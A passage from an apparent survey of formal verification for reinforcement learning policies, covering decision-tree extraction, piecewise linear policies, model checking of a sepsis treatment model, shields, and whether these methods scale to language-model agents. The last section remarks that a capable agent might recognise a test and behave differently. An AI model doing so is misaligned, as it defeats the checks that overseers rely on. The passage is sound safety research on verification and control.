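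The simplified Pong tree earned perfect reward but still had a fault. The solver Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network didn't fail in that case, so the extraction had introduced the fault, though the network may have others. Bastani and colleagues fixed the tree by adding one node at the top, and Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. Repairing a neural network so precisely would be much harder.

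The cart-pole proof is weaker because it covers ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. VIPER's trees are also larger than necessary for the reward they earn, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, avoid extraction errors by training a policy that is simple from the start. They divide the states into boxes. For each box, a neural network outputs the coefficients of one affine rule, for example

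action = −0.166 − 1.744x₁ − 1.823x₂.

The network can be any size, because after training the user runs it once per box, writes down the rules and discards the network. The rules reproduce the trained policy exactly. Flow*, a tool for reachability analysis, then checks the rules together with the equations of motion.

These policies earned about as much reward as ordinary networks on eight control tasks. Verification succeeded in all 26 test cases, compared with 20 for Polar, a tool that analyses ordinary networks, and was up to 438 times faster than Verisig 2.0, another such tool. The tools were checking different policies, so the speedup reflects the change of policy as well as the change of tool.

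The most impressive case is a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Tian and colleagues verified 15 steps in about 18 minutes, while the other two tools timed out after two steps. But the quadrotor needed only one box, so its whole policy was a single affine rule for each action. A harder task with 12 variables might need many boxes, and just halving each variable's range would give 4,096 boxes.

### Checking every state of a finite model

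If the environment has a finite number of states, a program can run the policy in each one and record its action. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that does this. It runs the policy in the starting state, looks up which states can follow and how likely each one is, and repeats this for every new state until none are left. The result is a Markov chain, a list of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The model checker Storm then computes the probability of any outcome of interest.

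*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) illustrates the calculation with a toy model. In the first state, treatment A leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to a second state with probability 0.7. In the second state, A leads to survival with probability 0.8 and to death with probability 0.2. A policy that always chooses A therefore has a survival probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Treatment B in the first state leads to the second state with probability 0.4 and otherwise to death, so choosing B first and then A lowers the survival probability to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. For either policy, the calculation requires running the network only twice and does not depend on its layers.

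The full model has 717 states and 25 possible treatments, and comes from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. Gross trained a network with four layers of 512 neurons and found a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve in the model. The worst policy would achieve 0.633. This result is expected, because the network learned from the model's own optimal policy. But the network relied mainly on how much fluid a patient had received in the previous four hours, and much less on the patient's condition, so it might do badly on patients who don't fit the model.

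These probabilities are exact for the model, which only approximates real patients. Its data are from 2001 to 2012, and its designers warn against using it to guide treatment.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) showed that the method also works for policies that choose actions at random. The program follows every action that has a non-zero probability and weights the results by those probabilities. In a version of the game Crazy Climber, the probability of a collision was 1 with the agent's actual random choices, but 0 if it always took its most probable action. Checking every possible action covered 40,960 states and took 22 minutes, compared with 8,192 states and two and a half minutes for the most probable actions alone.

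State-by-state checking requires discrete actions, a finite model with known probabilities, and a policy without memory. To handle a policy with memory, a user can add past observations to the state, but this multiplies the number of states. Continuous readings have to be divided into levels, which also produces many states. Ten levels for each of the Turtlebot's nine inputs would give a billion combinations, and the result would hold only for the simplified robot.

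### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces unsafe ones. A safety proof then concerns the shield and the environment, so it holds for any network behind the shield, even one that is still learning.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the process in a small grid world with slippery ground beside lava. The software automatically generates a model of the environment and computes the risk of entering the lava for every state and action. The shield then blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, only a few violations occurred during training. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava.

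A threshold above zero allows risks to accumulate. An agent that takes a separate 1% risk a hundred times has a 63% chance of an accident. A threshold of zero avoids this, but in some environments every action carries some risk.

The main obstacle is that a model of the environment is needed, but *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people seldom know the true transition probabilities. Its method estimates a range for each probability from samples and builds a shield that is safe for the worst values in those ranges. The guarantee holds for the real environment with high confidence, provided the list of states is right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) does without a complete model by training a second network to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. This made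 training considerably safer in simulated navigation tasks, but a learned estimate can be wrong, so it doesn't replace a proof.

A shield also needs the agent's current state as input. If another neural network estimates that state from camera images, its errors can cause the shield to allow unsafe actions, so that network needs to be verified too.

### The fallbacks compared

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it gives up |
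|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sampling | Thousands of runs; a realistic distribution of inputs | A bound on the output for, say, 99.9% of inputs | Rare and adversarial inputs |
| Randomized smoothing | Many runs per decision; a bounded value for each action | The same action under any small change to one observation | The original policy; speed |
| Extracted decision tree | A network to learn from; usually a model of the environment | Proofs about the tree | The network; some reward on harder tasks |
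| Piecewise linear policy | New training; equations of motion | Proofs about the new policy | The original policy; tasks that need too many boxes |
| State-by-state checking | A finite model with probabilities; no memory | Exact probabilities within the model | Everything the model leaves out |
| Shield | A model of the dangers; the true state during use | A limit on unsafe actions, whatever the network does | Some freedom of action |

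For a small controller with known physics, a simpler policy seems the best choice, since it gives the strongest proofs with little loss of reward. If the policy can't be changed, a shield offers the most protection when a trustworthy model exists, and sampling is the natural choice when none does. The methods also work well together; for example, sampling can estimate how often a shield has to intervene.

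### Are they enough for very large agents?

Language models trained with reinforcement learning are the hardest case. They are far larger than the transformers in the verification benchmarks, so guarantees for them come mainly from the fallbacks. There are reasonable grounds to think those guarantees can be useful.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, applied state-by-state checking to language models. One program describes each state in a prompt, the model replies, and another program converts the reply into an action. The checking worked without any analysis of the transformer. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake of 16 squares, driving a taxi without running out of fuel, and trading a single stock. The models generally did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning agents, but they were small open models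 that run on one local machine, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Sampling is practical at this scale too. If one run of an agent takes a minute, 9,230 runs take about six and a half days on a single machine and much less on many. A shield doesn't depend on the size of the model. For example, a rule that blocks any payment above a fixed amount works equally well for a network with a thousand parameters or a trillion.

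The argument against using these methods is based on what they require of the environment. Gross and colleagues needed a finite model and an agent without memory. The search agent in *MemPO* keeps a running summary, which the state would have to include. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible summaries of 100 tokens. No program can check them all, although a policy might reach only a small share of them. There is also no model of the web that gives the probability of each search result.

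Gross and colleagues also fixed the random seeds so that each prompt always led to the same reply. The result covers only that configuration. A different prompt, seed or model version makes a different policy, which needs a new check.

Statistical guarantees are weakest in the situations where people worry most about large agents. Users keep making new kinds of requests, and some users try to cause failures, so the inputs during use won't follow the test distribution. A capable agent might also recognise a test and behave differently, in which case even a large sample would be misleading.

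The case for the fallbacks is convincing when an agent has a few well-defined actions, or when the requirement is a firm limit on individual actions. It is much weaker for agents that browse the web or write code, because a series of permitted actions can still do harm. A shield can keep a running total to stop many small payments from exceeding a limit, but someone has to anticipate the danger and write a rule for it. None of the 2025 and 2026 research described here provides a general guarantee that web-browsing or coding agents will behave safely.
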